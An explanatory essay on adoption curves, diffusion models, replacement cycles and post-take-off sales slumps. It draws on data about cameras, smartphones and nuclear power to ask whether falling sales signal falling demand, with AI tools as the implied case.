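# What the Rise and Fall of Digital Camera and Smartphone Sales Suggests About Demand for AI

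## What does an adoption curve measure?

An adoption curve plots the number of people or firms that have taken up a product against time. Economists, sociologists and market forecasters use these curves to judge how far a product has spread and how much further it can spread. The curves are easy to misread because the number of users is different from the number of units sold each year, how much people use the product, and how much they spend on it.

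Japanese manufacturers, which own all the mainstream brands, shipped 121 million digital cameras in 2010 and about 8 million in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Digital Camera Shipments Increased Last Year for the First Time Since 2017* (2025). Meanwhile, people took far more photographs. *GDP-B*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, puts the worldwide number at 350 billion in 2010 and an estimated 2.5 trillion in 2017. The 2017 figure is probably too high. The research firm InfoTrends estimated 1.2 trillion for that year (Business Insider, *People will take 1.2 trillion digital photos this year*, 2017), and a 2025 forecast by Rise Above Research has the world passing 2.5 trillion only by 2029 (The Dead Pixels Society, *Rise Above Research estimates more than 2.5 trillion images will be taken*). But even 1.2 trillion is more than three times the 2010 number, so the fall in camera shipments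 did not mean that people were losing interest in photography.

People could make the same mistake about artificial intelligence (AI). Some predict that demand for AI will flatten or shrink once the tools are good enough for what most people want. Cameras look like a precedent, and so do smartphones, whose sales stopped growing in the late 2010s while the number of users kept rising. Whether they are precedents depends on what "demand" means.

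### Five quantities

*Adopters* are the people or firms that use a product at all. The *installed base* is the number of units in use at a given time, which is larger than the number of adopters if some adopters own two. *Units sold per year* is the figure that manufacturers and the trade press usually report.

The *amount of use*, counted in photographs, hours or kilometres, is the number of adopters multiplied by the depth of use, which is how much each adopter uses the product on average. It is often the hardest of the five to measure. In *How many pictures?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans found no solid data on how many photographs people take without sharing them, and thought the total could be two to ten times the number shared. Finally, *spending* is everything buyers pay for the units and for whatever the units consume.

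To see how these differ, suppose 400 households in a town own a label printer at the end of year 1, and 300 of them bought it that year. A printer costs $50, tape costs 10 cents a label, and each household prints 20 labels a year.

| | Adopters (households) | Installed base (printers) | Printers sold | Labels printed | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 400 | 400 | 300 | 8,000 | $15,800 |
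| Year 2 | 600 | 600 | 200 | 18,000 | $9,800 |
| Year 3 | 550 | 650 | 100 | 11,000 | $10,600 |
| Year 4 | 500 | 600 | 120 | 20,000 | $6,800 |

In year 2 the price of a printer drops to $40, where it stays. Another 200 households buy one, and every household now prints 30 labels. Sales and spending both fall, although the printer has more users than before and they use it more.

In year 3 the manufacturer raises the price of tape to 60 cents a label. Fifty households throw their printers away, 100 others buy a second one for the garage, and the remaining households all go back to printing 20 labels. There are now fewer users, but together they own more printers, print fewer labels and pay more.

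In year 4, tape is back at 10 cents. Another 50 households leave, and the remaining 500 print 40 labels each. Of those 500, 120 replace a broken printer. The number of adopters falls while the number of labels nearly doubles. For any two columns of the table, there is a year in which one rose and the other fell.

This has also happened in real markets, including photography. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, gave the figures in a 2017 talk, *Measurement Challenges in High Tech*. The average American household spent $52.83 on film and processing in 2000 and $5.40 in 2014. Worldwide, people took 80 billion photographs in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2015. The cost of one more picture had fallen from about 50 cents to nothing, so people took twenty times as many, while American households' spending on film and processing fell by about 90 percent.

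Spending is also a poor guide to what a product is worth to its users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 213 students at a Dutch university how much money they would want in return for a month without their phone's camera. To give the answers real consequences, the researchers told them that one in fifty would enter a lottery for real money, and that the winners would have their lenses sealed with tape. The median was about €68 a month, with a wide margin of error (€34 to €137). Analysts estimate that the cameras in a flagship phone cost $20 to $35 to make, which is a one-time cost. The gap is large and doesn't appear in sales figures, although Dutch students aren't representative of all phone users.

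### The S-curve and the hump

The classic study of adoption is *Hybrid Corn* (1957), in which the economist Zvi Griliches examined American farmers' switch to hybrid seed from the 1930s on. Breeders produce this seed by crossing inbred lines, and it yields about 15 to 20 per cent more than the older open-pollinated varieties. Griliches fitted a curve to the switch in each state and crop district, and almost everywhere it had the shape of a stretched S. His shorter account, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), explains that change is slow at first, speeds up until about the midpoint, and slows again as it approaches its final level.

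The curve he used is the logistic:

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the number of adopters at time t. L is the ceiling, the number of people who will ever adopt, and the midpoint t₀ is the date at which half of them have adopted. The growth rate k sets how steep the curve is, and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. With time in years, adoption goes from 12 to 88 per cent of the ceiling in about four years if k is 1 and about eight if k is 0.5.

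The value of k varies widely between products. In *Innovation and Diffusion*, a survey of this research, Bronwyn Hall (2004) notes that the clothes washer took more than 40 years to spread from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while the video cassette recorder took less than ten. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of all households, k is below 0.055 for the washer and above 0.22 for the recorder.

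Hall describes two explanations for the S shape. One is that people differ in how much they stand to gain. If most are near the average and the price falls steadily, a few enthusiasts buy early, the large middle group buys at around the same time, and a few stragglers remain. The other is that people learn about the product from those who already have it, so adoption spreads like a cold. The two can operate together, and each produces an S.

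The number of *new* adopters per year follows a different curve. It is the slope of the S, and for the logistic it equals

k × N × (1 − N/L).

On the learning explanation, N is the number of people who can spread the word, and 1 − N/L is the share of eventual adopters who have yet to hear it or act on it. New adoption is slow at first because few people can spread the word, and it slows again later because hardly anyone is left to adopt. It peaks when N is half of L. With a ceiling of 1,000 households and k equal to 1, 250 households a year adopt when 500 have the product, but only 90 a year adopt when 900 have it. The graph of new adopters is therefore a hump that turns down while half of the eventual adopters have yet to buy, so a fall in new adopters isn't evidence that people are giving the product up.

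The sociologist Everett Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, drew the same data both ways to make this point. He also reported a count of CAT scanners, the X-ray machines that build up cross-sections of the body, in the United States. There were 475 in 1976, 901 in 1977 and 1,042 in 1978. The total kept climbing, but the yearly addition went from 426 to 141. (It then recovered somewhat, to 206 and 223. Real humps are lumpier than the formula.)

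Rogers divided adopters into five groups by date of adoption. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation* lists them with their shares: innovators (2.5 per cent), early adopters (13.5), the early majority (34), the late majority (34) and laggards (16). Rogers set these shares by cutting a bell curve at fixed distances from its average, so they are not findings about any particular product. They describe the order in which adopters take up a product, but not how many people will adopt it.

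That number is L, and it need not include everyone. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt were planting hybrids on nearly all their corn land, but in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas the share had settled at 30 to 60 per cent, because the seed was not profitable on poor land. Griliches added that better hybrids would raise the ceiling. A flat S-curve shows the limit of adoption only for a given product at a given price.

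Adoption curves measure different things, so it helps to check the vertical axis before drawing conclusions from one. Griliches measured the share of land under hybrid corn, not the share of farmers who grew it. In Iowa, almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrids on the first try, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed ran ahead of the share of land. His curve therefore combines how many farmers used hybrids with how much of their land they planted with them. Hall's main example, electric motors in American factories, plots horsepower.

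### Saturation, maturity and substitution

Sales of a product can fall for quite different reasons, and a chart of yearly sales looks much the same in each case.

A market is saturated when nearly everyone who will adopt a product has done so. Sales then consist almost entirely of replacements and second units, but the adopters still use the product and may be using it more than ever.

A product reaches maturity when a new version adds little that most buyers value. Owners then keep what they have for longer. This can happen before saturation, while people are still buying their first unit, or long after saturation. Predictions about "good enough" AI are primarily predictions of maturity. A product is good enough, at a given price and for a given use, when most buyers would not pay for a better one.

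Substitution means buyers switch to a different product that does the same job. The number of adopters and the installed base of the old product both fall, but demand for the job may be strong. Among the Dutch students, 59 per cent owned no camera except the one in their phone, and they took an average of about 22 pictures a week with it.

The logistic curve models only saturation. It leaves out upgrades, and N never falls. Hall explains why it is usually fair to assume that N won't fall: people rarely abandon a new technology for the old one, because they spend most of the money and learning effort at the start and can't recover either by stopping. She allows for exceptions such as hula hoops, diets and management fashions. But her argument is about returning to an old technology, so it doesn't rule out a switch to a newer one, which is what camera buyers made.

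### Durable goods and services

Cameras, phones and label printers are durable goods, which buyers pay for once and use for years. Buyers pay for a service as they use it, by the unit or by the month. The same adoption curve can therefore produce very different revenue for the seller. If 1,000 households each buy a printer that never breaks, the manufacturer sells 1,000 printers and then no more. If the same households each pay $10 a month for a service, the provider takes in $120,000 a year for as long as they all stay.

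Hybrid corn seed is a physical good, but its sales behave like those of the service because farmers have to buy it every year. Seed saved from a hybrid crop loses much of the advantage. Seed sales therefore rose along with the S-shaped adoption curve and then levelled off, without a later fall. Photography moved away from repeat purchases when digital cameras replaced film, because people no longer paid for every picture, only for the camera.

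Spending on a service can hold up long after the last new customer has arrived, but it can also drop quickly. Hall's explanation of why adopters stay assumes a large cost at the start and little or no fee afterwards, as with a durable good. A subscriber has often paid very little up front and faces a new bill every month, so cancelling loses little and saves money immediately.

AI tools are mostly services. A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that replies to written instructions with text, such as an answer, a translation or computer code. Providers measure its use in tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than the average word, and typically charge software developers by the token. Subscribers instead pay a flat fee, usually monthly, to use a model through an app or a website up to some limit. A subscriber who doubles their use within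 that limit uses more tokens without increasing the provider's revenue.

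## Why can sales fall while the number of users still grows?

Sales of a durable good consist of first purchases and repeat purchases. First purchases rise and then fall with the number of new adopters. Repeat purchases depend on how long owners keep what they have. A fall in either can reduce total sales even in a year when the number of users grows.

### First purchases

The standard model of first purchases comes from the American marketing scholar Frank Bass, who published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). (The title contains a misprint: "for Model" should be "Model for".) Bass assumed that a person's chance of buying for the first time depends on how many others have already bought:

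f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + q × F(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing. Since 1 − F(t) is the share who have yet to buy, the left-hand side is the rate at which those remaining people buy, which statisticians call a hazard rate. First purchases per year equal f(t) times the number of eventual buyers, which is hard to estimate early in a product's life.

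The coefficient p measures influence from outside, such as advertising, and q measures the influence of people who already have the product (Peres, Muller and Mahajan, 2010, *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*). Bass and many of his followers took q to mean word of mouth, but the equation doesn't require that. q would also be higher if a product became more useful as more people owned it, as a fax machine does, or if some people bought it to keep up with their neighbours. Other researchers think imitation matters much less than differences in income and patience, the first of Hall's two explanations for the S-curve. Either process can produce an S-curve, so a good fit doesn't show that buyers are imitating each other.

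If p is zero, the Bass curve is the logistic curve, with q in place of k. If p is larger than q, first purchases fall from launch. Usually q is much larger than p, so first purchases rise to a peak and then fall.

Typical values are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, with time in years. Suppose 1,000 households will eventually buy a label printer. They buy 30 a year at launch and about 111 a year at the peak six years later, when 46 per cent of them have a printer. By year twelve, first purchases have fallen by more than two thirds from that peak, to 34 a year, while the number of owners has nearly doubled, to 91 per cent of the households.

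When sales peak, households without a printer buy one at a rate of about 20 per cent a year. Six years later the rate is about 38 per cent, but so few of these households remain that sales are much lower.

Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. He also used it to make a long-range forecast for colour television sets. But the model covers only each household's first purchase. Muller and Peres point out in *Innovation Diffusion* that the Bass process ends once everyone in the market has bought, whereas real consumers go on to buy newer versions.

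### Adding replacements

*Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy, 2025) includes the later purchases. It assumes that the number of units in use follows a logistic curve and then stays at its ceiling, and calculates how many units manufacturers must produce each year to keep it on that curve as old units go out of service.

Production in any year has two parts. One is the growth of the installed base, which is the slope of the adoption curve. The other is replacement. In year 10, manufacturers have to replace the units from year 0 that lasted ten years, the units from year 1 that lasted nine, and so on. Some of those units were themselves replacements. In symbols,

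P(t) = N′(t) + ∫ P(t − θ) w(θ) dθ

where P is production, N′ is the slope of the curve for the installed base, and w(θ) describes how likely a unit is to go out of service at age θ. The integral adds up the replacements over all ages.

Once the base has stopped growing, only replacements are left, and production settles at the renewal level:

K / A

Once the installed base stops growing, annual sales settle at about K/A, where K is the final installed base and A is the average life of a unit in years. If households own 1,000 printers that last ten years on average, they need 100 new ones a year, however quickly they bought their first printers.

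It does make a difference to what happens on the way there. Le Bihan and colleagues measure the speed of adoption by a deployment time, D, which is half the time the base takes to go from 27 to 73 per cent of its ceiling. (It equals 1/k in the logistic formula.) The curve is steepest at its midpoint, where the base grows by K/(4D) units a year. If that growth alone exceeds the renewal level, production must later come down:

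K / (4D) > K / A, or D < A / 4

So sales overshoot whenever the deployment time, D, is less than a quarter of the average life. In the earlier example of 1,000 households with k equal to 1, D is one year and first purchases peak at 250 a year. If printers last ten years, sales must eventually fall by at least 60 per cent, to the renewal level of 100 a year, although every household still has a printer. If they last two years, the renewal level is 500 a year, and replacements more than make up for the decline in first purchases.

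This simple condition misses some overshoots because it counts only first purchases. By the midpoint of the curve, some of the earliest units have gone out of service, and their replacements add to the peak. When Le Bihan and colleagues included the first round of replacements, they found that sales overshoot if D is less than about 0.27 to 0.34 times the average life, depending on how lifetimes are distributed around the average. In other words, sales overshoot if more than roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the final installed base goes into service within one average lifetime.

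After an overshoot, sales can fall well below the renewal level, because most units are still too new to need replacing. Sales pick up again when the units bought during the boom wear out. These waves can continue for several product lifetimes if nearly all units last about the same time, but they soon fade if lifetimes vary a lot, because the replacements are spread out.

In the trough after the first sales peak, manufacturers' factories stand partly idle and skilled workers leave. This can happen with any equipment that buyers install quickly compared with how long it lasts, which could include the chips that run AI models.

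### Nuclear plants and smartphones

Le Bihan and colleagues fitted the model to two technologies. For nuclear power, they used total generating capacity in gigawatts as the installed base and the capacity newly connected to the grid each year as production. For smartphones, they used subscriptions as the installed base and yearly sales as production. The first three rows of the table give their figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

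| | Nuclear power | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|
| Final installed base (K) | 363.5 gigawatts | 6.94 billion |
| Deployment time (D) | 4.35 years | 2.49 years |
| Average life (A) | 50 years | 3.7 years |
| D divided by A | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Fastest growth of the base, K/(4D) | 20.9 gigawatts a year | 0.70 billion a year |
| Renewal level, K/A | 7.3 gigawatts a year | 1.88 billion a year |

Nuclear power is far below the threshold, so new connections were expected to overshoot the renewal level. At their peak in 1982, they were nearly three times that level. By the 2000s they had fallen by almost 90 per cent, even though capacity in service had roughly doubled on the fitted curve. New connections fell much further than the renewal level would suggest because few plants were old enough to need replacing.

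The model matches the nuclear data well, but this isn't a very demanding test. While hardly any plants close, new connections must roughly equal the growth in capacity, so any model that fits the capacity curve closely will also get the connections about right. The model's distinctive prediction is a second wave of construction about fifty years after the first, with a peak in the early 2030s. Operators may refurbish old plants instead of replacing them, which the model doesn't explicitly include.

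Smartphones spread faster than nuclear power in calendar time, but their deployment counts as slow relative to how long each phone lasts. On the fitted curve, first purchases peaked in 2015. Replacement purchases were growing fast enough to offset the decline that followed, so in the model, total sales rise to a plateau without peaking.

The smartphone fit is weaker. Le Bihan and colleagues warn that their sales sources are unreliable, that their choice of average phone life is arbitrary, and that the agreement with the data "should not be seen as an uncompromising validation". They chose 3.7 years because it gave the most consistent results, so the fit is not independent evidence that phones last that long. The number of subscriptions also differs from the number of phones, since one phone can hold two SIM cards.

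No single average lifetime fits phone sales in both the 2010s and the 2020s. A lifetime of a little under four years fits sales of new phones in the 2010s, but gives too high a plateau afterwards. The plateau in the 2020s suggests 4.5 years, which fits the 2010s badly.

Le Bihan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to second-hand phones, which became much more common in the late 2010s. They suggest two ways to model these phones. The first counts each resale as a new phone and keeps the average lifetime fixed. New and second-hand sales together then fit the curve well. The second counts only new phones and lets the average lifetime increase over time.

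Because phones are resold, a phone's life can be longer than the replacement cycle, which is how long one owner keeps it. If the first owner keeps a phone for three years and then sells it to someone who uses it for another year and a half, the phone's life is four and a half years. The phone's life determines how many new ones manufacturers need to produce.

The bigger difficulty is that the average life depends partly on owners' choices. Utilities run nuclear plants for as long as they can, but phone owners often replace a phone because they want a newer model, and manufacturers encourage this by bringing out new versions. If the new versions become less attractive, owners can keep their current phones for longer.

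### When owners wait longer

Suppose people use 4.8 billion phones, keep each one for three years and never resell. They need 1.6 billion new phones a year. If they start keeping each phone for four years, they need 1.2 billion, so sales fall by a quarter even though no one has stopped using a phone.

Growth in the number of users may not offset the fall in replacement sales. If the installed base grows by 5 per cent in a year, that adds 240 million first purchases to the 1.2 billion replacements. Total sales are then 1.44 billion, 10 per cent less than before. To hold sales at 1.6 billion, the number of phones in use would have to grow by 400 million every year.

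The change can also cause a deeper drop at first. If the replacement cycle lengthens steadily from three years to four over two years, owners replace in those two years only the phones they would otherwise have replaced in one. Sales therefore fall to 800 million a year, half the old level. In the next two years they return to 1.6 billion a year, because the owners who waited are now buying. If everyone kept their phones for exactly four years, sales would go on alternating between the two levels. Real owners keep their phones for different lengths of time, so the swings would fade and sales would settle near 1.2 billion a year.

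A sharp fall in sales can thus exaggerate how much habits have changed, and the rebound can look like a return to normal even when replacement sales are permanently lower. To separate the temporary change in sales from the permanent one, an analyst needs to know how many phones are in use and how old they are.

When people wait longer to replace their phones, sales can fall even as the number of users grows, whatever the reason for the wait. Phones may have become more durable or more expensive, or new ones may not be much better than old ones, and only the last of these would mean the technology has matured.

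This all assumes that people keep using the same kind of product. Le Bihan and colleagues restrict their model to technologies that improve gradually, and exclude cases such as music storage, where cassettes, CDs and digital files each replaced an earlier format. When users switch to a substitute, the old product has no lasting base of users to buy newer versions.

### The slump after take-off

Real sales curves are bumpier than those in either model. Marketing researchers have studied many products to find out what usually happens after take-off, the sudden jump in sales that begins rapid growth.

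*Growing, Growing, Gone* (Golder and Tellis, 2004) examined 30 product categories. On average, sales of a new consumer durable grew by 45 per cent a year for eight years, to about twenty times their starting level. They then fell by 15 per cent and stayed below their peak for five years. Products whose sales jumped most at take-off tended to have the largest declines.

The slowdown came when 34 per cent of the population had the product, about half of those who would ever have it. First purchases peak near that point on the Bass and logistic curves.

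Golder and Tellis favour a different explanation, informational cascades. People take other people's purchases as a sign that a product is worth having, so sales can grow faster than the product's merits alone would justify. When a recession makes some buyers hold back, others take that as a sign not to buy, and sales drop quickly. In line with this, a slowdown was less likely when the economy was growing faster. It was also less likely when prices were falling steeply or few people had the product yet, but we would expect that even without cascades.

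Sales sometimes fall from a peak, then recover and pass it. *Riding the Saddle* (Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, 2002) named this pattern a saddle, after its shape. The paper examined 32 consumer electronics markets in the United States and found saddles in a third to a half of them, depending on whether sales had to fall by at least 20 per cent or at least 10 per cent to count. In both cases, the trough had to last at least two years.

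One explanation for the saddle divides buyers into an early market of enthusiasts and a larger main market that pays little attention to them. If the main market is slow to start buying, sales to enthusiasts can run out first, so total sales dip. In simulations of individual buyers, more than half of the products had a saddle when communication between the two groups was weak. Fewer than 5 per cent did when buyers influenced the other group almost as much as their own.

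Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues (2006), in *Blazing Saddles*, turned this idea into a pair of linked Bass equations:

E′ = (p + a × E/Nₑ) × (Nₑ − E)

M′ = ((b × M + c × E) / (Nₑ + Nₘ)) × (Nₘ − M)

E and M are the numbers of early and main-market buyers so far, E′ and M′ are the rates at which those numbers are growing, and Nₑ and Nₘ are the sizes of the two markets. The coefficients a and b measure influence within each market, and c measures the influence of early buyers on the main market. In their illustration, the early market is 16 per cent of the total, p is 0.02, a is 0.75, b is 0.5 and c is only 0.07. Total sales rise, dip as the early market fills up, and then climb to a much higher peak.

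The researchers tested the equations on American sales of seven products. The model reproduced a drop in sales for personal computers, video recorders, video games and cordless phones. For CD players and answering machines, it produced only a delay in growth. Mobile phones had no clear saddle. Seven products with about 23 yearly observations each is not much data for this many coefficients. For three products, the researchers also had to assume the size of the main market because sales hadn't peaked yet.

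In the largest of these studies, *Getting a Grip on the Saddle* (2011), Chandrasekaran and Tellis collected sales figures from 1950 to 2008 for ten products in Japan, Canada, the United States and 16 European countries. Six of the products were kitchen and laundry appliances, such as dishwashers and freezers, and the other four were DVD players, personal computers, video recorders and video cameras. Chandrasekaran and Tellis counted a saddle as starting when sales fell for at least two years in a row and dropped at least 10 per cent below their peak.

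Of the 156 product-country pairs in which sales had taken off, 148 later had a slump of this kind. In 120 of those 148, sales had passed their previous peak by the time the data ended.

| | Kitchen and laundry | Information and entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| Slumps | 96 | 52 |
| Average time from take-off to slump | 10.3 years | 6.7 years |
| Average share of households with the product at the start | 33% | 26% |
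| Average fall in the first year | 10% | 17% |
| Recoveries | 84 | 36 |
| Average time to recovery | 8.5 years | 6.6 years |

Sales fell by an average of 29 per cent at their lowest point and stayed below their old peak for most of a decade, but ownership kept rising. The average share of households with the product was about 31 per cent when the slump began and 41 per cent at recovery, although the second figure leaves out the cases that never recovered.

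Chandrasekaran and Tellis compared three explanations for falling sales: a gap between early and main markets, recessions, and technological change that makes buyers wait for something better. They found support for the gap and technological change among information and entertainment products, and for recessions and technological change among kitchen and laundry products. But recessions also mattered for information and entertainment products when they measured the business cycle by changes in economic growth.

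The evidence for a gap between markets is indirect. Chandrasekaran and Tellis couldn't observe who was talking to whom, so they checked whether slumps in sales of a given product began at similar levels of ownership in different countries. Slumps in information and entertainment products did. But in the Bass model, which has only one market and no gap, first purchases also peak at a particular level of ownership, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

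Recessions can explain the start of a slump better than its length. Chandrasekaran and Tellis note that economic contractions typically last 6 to 16 months, much less than the slumps. Buyers may account for part of the difference by being slow to return. Deleersnyder and colleagues (2004) found that sales of durables fall much faster in contractions than they recover in expansions. But buyers' caution seems unlikely to explain the whole gap of seven or eight years.

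Chandrasekaran and Tellis measured technological change by counting American patents for each product, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. More patenting went with a higher chance of a slump and, for information and entertainment products, a higher chance of recovery too. Buyers might wait for a better version and then buy it when it arrives, but patent counts can't show when people waited or when they bought.

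The three explanations leave out replacement purchases, although the sales figures include them. Sales of a product that spreads quickly and lasts for many years could slump when first purchases decline, then recover when the early units wear out and are replaced. The long slumps in kitchen appliance sales are at least consistent with this. Testing it would require separate figures for first purchases and replacements.

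Sales usually recover after a slump, as they did in 120 of 148 cases. That rate may be too high for new products in general, because the study covers only products that took off and leaves out those that failed early. But some of the 28 slumps without a recovery were still recent when the data ended in 2008, so sales may have recovered later. DVD players, for example, had recovered by then in only one of the ten countries where their sales had slumped.

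In other cases, sales never returned to their old peak. Chandrasekaran and Tellis estimate that about 11 per cent of slumps in information and entertainment products are permanent. Video recorder sales in Spain and Portugal began to recover, but they never reached their earlier peak and were falling again by the end of the data, probably because DVD players had arrived.

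## When is a product good enough, and what does that do to demand?

People often say that owners keep their phones longer because phones have become good enough. This explanation is circular if the only evidence for it is that sales fell, because it would then fit any fall in sales, including one during a recession.

A product is good enough for a particular buyer and use if the next improvement costs more than the buyer would pay for it. Researchers can check whether a product is good enough without looking at total sales. They can see which model people choose when a shop sells a better one and a plainer one side by side, or offer people an upgrade at different prices.

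The definition is about the value of the next improvement, not of the whole product. The Dutch students wanted about €68 to go a month without their phone's camera, but we can't infer from that whether they would have paid €5 for a sharper one. Whether a product is good enough also depends on its use. A camera that satisfies someone at a birthday party may be useless for photographing birds.

The cost of an improvement depends on whether the buyer needs a replacement anyway. Suppose a better camera is worth $60 a year to someone who keeps each phone for three years, or $180 in all. If her phone has just broken and the model with the better camera costs $100 more than the plain one, she should pay the extra. If her phone still works, getting the better camera means buying a whole new phone, perhaps for $600, so she should keep the one she has. A phone without the better camera can be good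 enough to keep but not good enough to buy. A market can therefore have long replacement cycles and strong sales of expensive models at the same time.

### The upgrade rule

An owner gains by replacing a working unit if

G × T > P − R

G is how much more the new unit is worth to the owner per year than the old one, and T is the number of years the owner expects to use it. P is the price of the new unit and R is the resale value of the old one.

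Suppose a new phone costs $1,000, the old one would sell for $200, and the owner will use the new phone for four years. Upgrading costs $800, so the new phone has to be worth at least $200 a year more than the old one. If it runs banking and map apps that the old phone can't, it might be worth $300 more a year, and the owner upgrades. If it only has a slightly better screen, it might be worth $50 more a year, and the owner keeps the old phone.

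Small improvements add up, however, so an owner who skips this year's model may want the one that comes out three years later. The rule compares upgrading now with not upgrading at all, and says nothing about the best time to do it. For that, suppose that each year's model is worth g dollars a year more than the last, and that upgrading always costs C dollars after resale. Someone who upgrades every n years pays C/n a year. On average, their phone is n/2 years behind the newest model, which costs them gn/2 a year in lost value. The sum of the two is smallest when

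n = √(2C/g)

| Cost of upgrading (C) | Value added by each year's model (g) | Best replacement cycle (n) | Spending per owner per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $100 a year | 4 years | $200 |
| $1,250 | $100 a year | 5 years | $250 |
| $800 | $25 a year | 8 years | $100 |

In the second row, phones improve as fast as in the first but cost more. Owners keep them for five years instead of four, so replacement sales fall by a fifth, but spending rises by a quarter. In the third row, phones cost the same as in the first but improve more slowly, and both sales and spending fall by half.

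Few owners do this arithmetic, and resale values fall as phones age. Phones also break. If most fail after six years, owners will not wait eight to replace them, and many will buy a new phone that is barely better than the old one was before it broke.

### Performance that outruns its buyers

The best-known account of what happens when products become good enough comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who studied computer disk drive makers. Christensen (1997), in *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, a chapter of *The Innovator's Dilemma*, argued that engineers had often improved products faster than the market needed or could absorb. He called the result performance oversupply, and others call it overshoot.

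In Christensen's account, established companies improve their products for their most demanding customers, who pay the most. Performance eventually passes what ordinary customers can use. A rival product that is worse by the usual measure, but smaller, cheaper or more convenient, can then win those customers once it meets their needs. Christensen called such products disruptive. For example, small disk drives held less data than large ones, but once they held enough for a desktop computer, computer makers began to choose drives by physical size instead of capacity.

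Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, add that disruptive products can start with people who had not been buying that kind of product at all. Xerox sold its early photocopiers to large corporations at high prices, while school librarians and bowling-league operators made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s, other companies introduced personal copiers that these small customers could afford.

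This theory is about which companies win, and it doesn't predict that total demand will fall. In the copier example, a cheaper product that was good enough brought in new buyers. According to *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), Clark Gilbert (2003) went further and argued that the whole market had grown in every industry that disruption had changed. Sales of the older product can still collapse even when the whole market grows.

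The business scholar Ron Adner worked out the buyers' side of the theory. In *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (2001), he and Levinthal modelled buyers who differ in the minimum performance they will accept. Above that minimum, they value each further improvement less than the one before.

Suppose a buyer won't consider a laptop that runs for less than four hours on its battery. Going from four hours to eight is worth $200 to her, from eight to twelve $60, and from twelve to sixteen only $10. If each extra four hours adds $50 to the price, twelve hours is good enough for her.

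Suppose a heavy laptop's battery always lasts four hours longer than a light one's. When the heavy laptop runs for eight hours and the light one for four, the extra four hours are worth $200 to her, and she will probably put up with the weight. When they run for sixteen and twelve hours, those four extra hours are worth only $10, so she will choose by weight or price, and she may pick the light laptop even though its battery still lasts four hours less. This is why competition tends to move to price and convenience when performance is high.

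Adner published a formal version of this argument in 2002, showing that different groups of buyers increasingly consider the same products as performance improves. Christensen and his co-authors have since made it part of their explanation. *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition* (Adner and Zemsky, 2005) found that the threat to an established technology also depends on how fast each technology advances, how many firms use it, how large the groups of buyers are, and whether firms can charge each group a different price.

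Engineers usually call a technology mature when it becomes hard to improve. In *A Demand-Based Perspective on Technology Life Cycles*, Adner (2004) pointed out that demand can mature first, when buyers place little value on improvements that engineers can still make.

### How common is overshoot?

Christensen and Michael Raynor wrote that improvement "almost always" outruns what customers can use. King and Baatartogtokh (2015) tested this in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* They interviewed at least one expert on each of 77 cases from two of Christensen's books, without mentioning the theory until the end. In 60 of the cases, the experts thought that the established companies' products neither exceeded customers' needs nor were likely to. The researchers also asked whether the established companies had been improving their products, could have responded, and went on to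 flounder. Only seven cases fitted the theory on all four points.

The result is damaging because Christensen and Raynor chose these cases as examples of their theory. The experts may have misjudged some cases, but they would have to be wrong about many of them for "almost always" to be correct.

The experts might also have found more overshoot if they had been asked what customers would pay for instead of what customers needed. One expert, a doctor, asked what overshoot in surgery would look like: "too little risk of death?" Patients always want less risk, so judged by need, surgery can never be good enough. But a patient or an insurer may refuse to pay $50,000 for a very slightly safer operation.

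Other critics doubt that the theory can predict anything. Christensen and Joseph Bower expected 1.8-inch disk drives to displace 2.5-inch ones, but manufacturers stopped making the smaller drives. In 2003, Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-rays and other radiation imaging, but it didn't.

Christensen and his colleagues reply that people often apply the word "disruptive" to cases the theory doesn't cover, and that the failure of some disruptive companies doesn't refute it. They also point to successful predictions. In a 2004 book, Christensen and others forecast how new technologies would affect six industries, and later events were consistent with the forecasts in four. Raynor used the theory to predict from business plans which of 48 new ventures at Intel would survive, and his predictions were more accurate than chance. Business students also made better predictions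 about these ventures after a lesson in the theory. In their 2018 review, Christensen and his colleagues concede that the student experiment was small and that survival is a crude measure of success.

These replies are about which companies succeed. They don't rebut the finding that most of the cases showed no overshoot, so anyone who claims that a particular product has overshot its buyers' needs has to provide evidence about that product.

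### Competing with products already sold

When a company's product is good enough and lasts for years, its new units compete with the ones it has already sold. An owner who keeps an old unit gives up only its resale value, which may be very little.

The economist Ronald Coase described a related problem in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). Suppose a company is the only maker of label printers, which cost it $10 each to produce. A printer is worth $100 to 500 households and $40 to another 500. The company would like to charge the first group $100 and then cut the price to $40 for the second. But if the first group expects the cut, many will wait for it. Coase argued that if the company can cut its price quickly and buyers are willing to wait, it may have to charge little more than its costs from the start. It can avoid this by renting out the printers or by committing not to sell more later.

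It can also make printers that wear out sooner. In *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986), Jeremy Bulow showed that a monopolist that doesn't fear new competitors has an incentive to make its products less durable than is efficient. Printers that still work next year reduce what people will pay for next year's printers, and today's buyers know this. Competition can weaken or reverse the incentive, because a company may lose customers to a rival whose products last longer.

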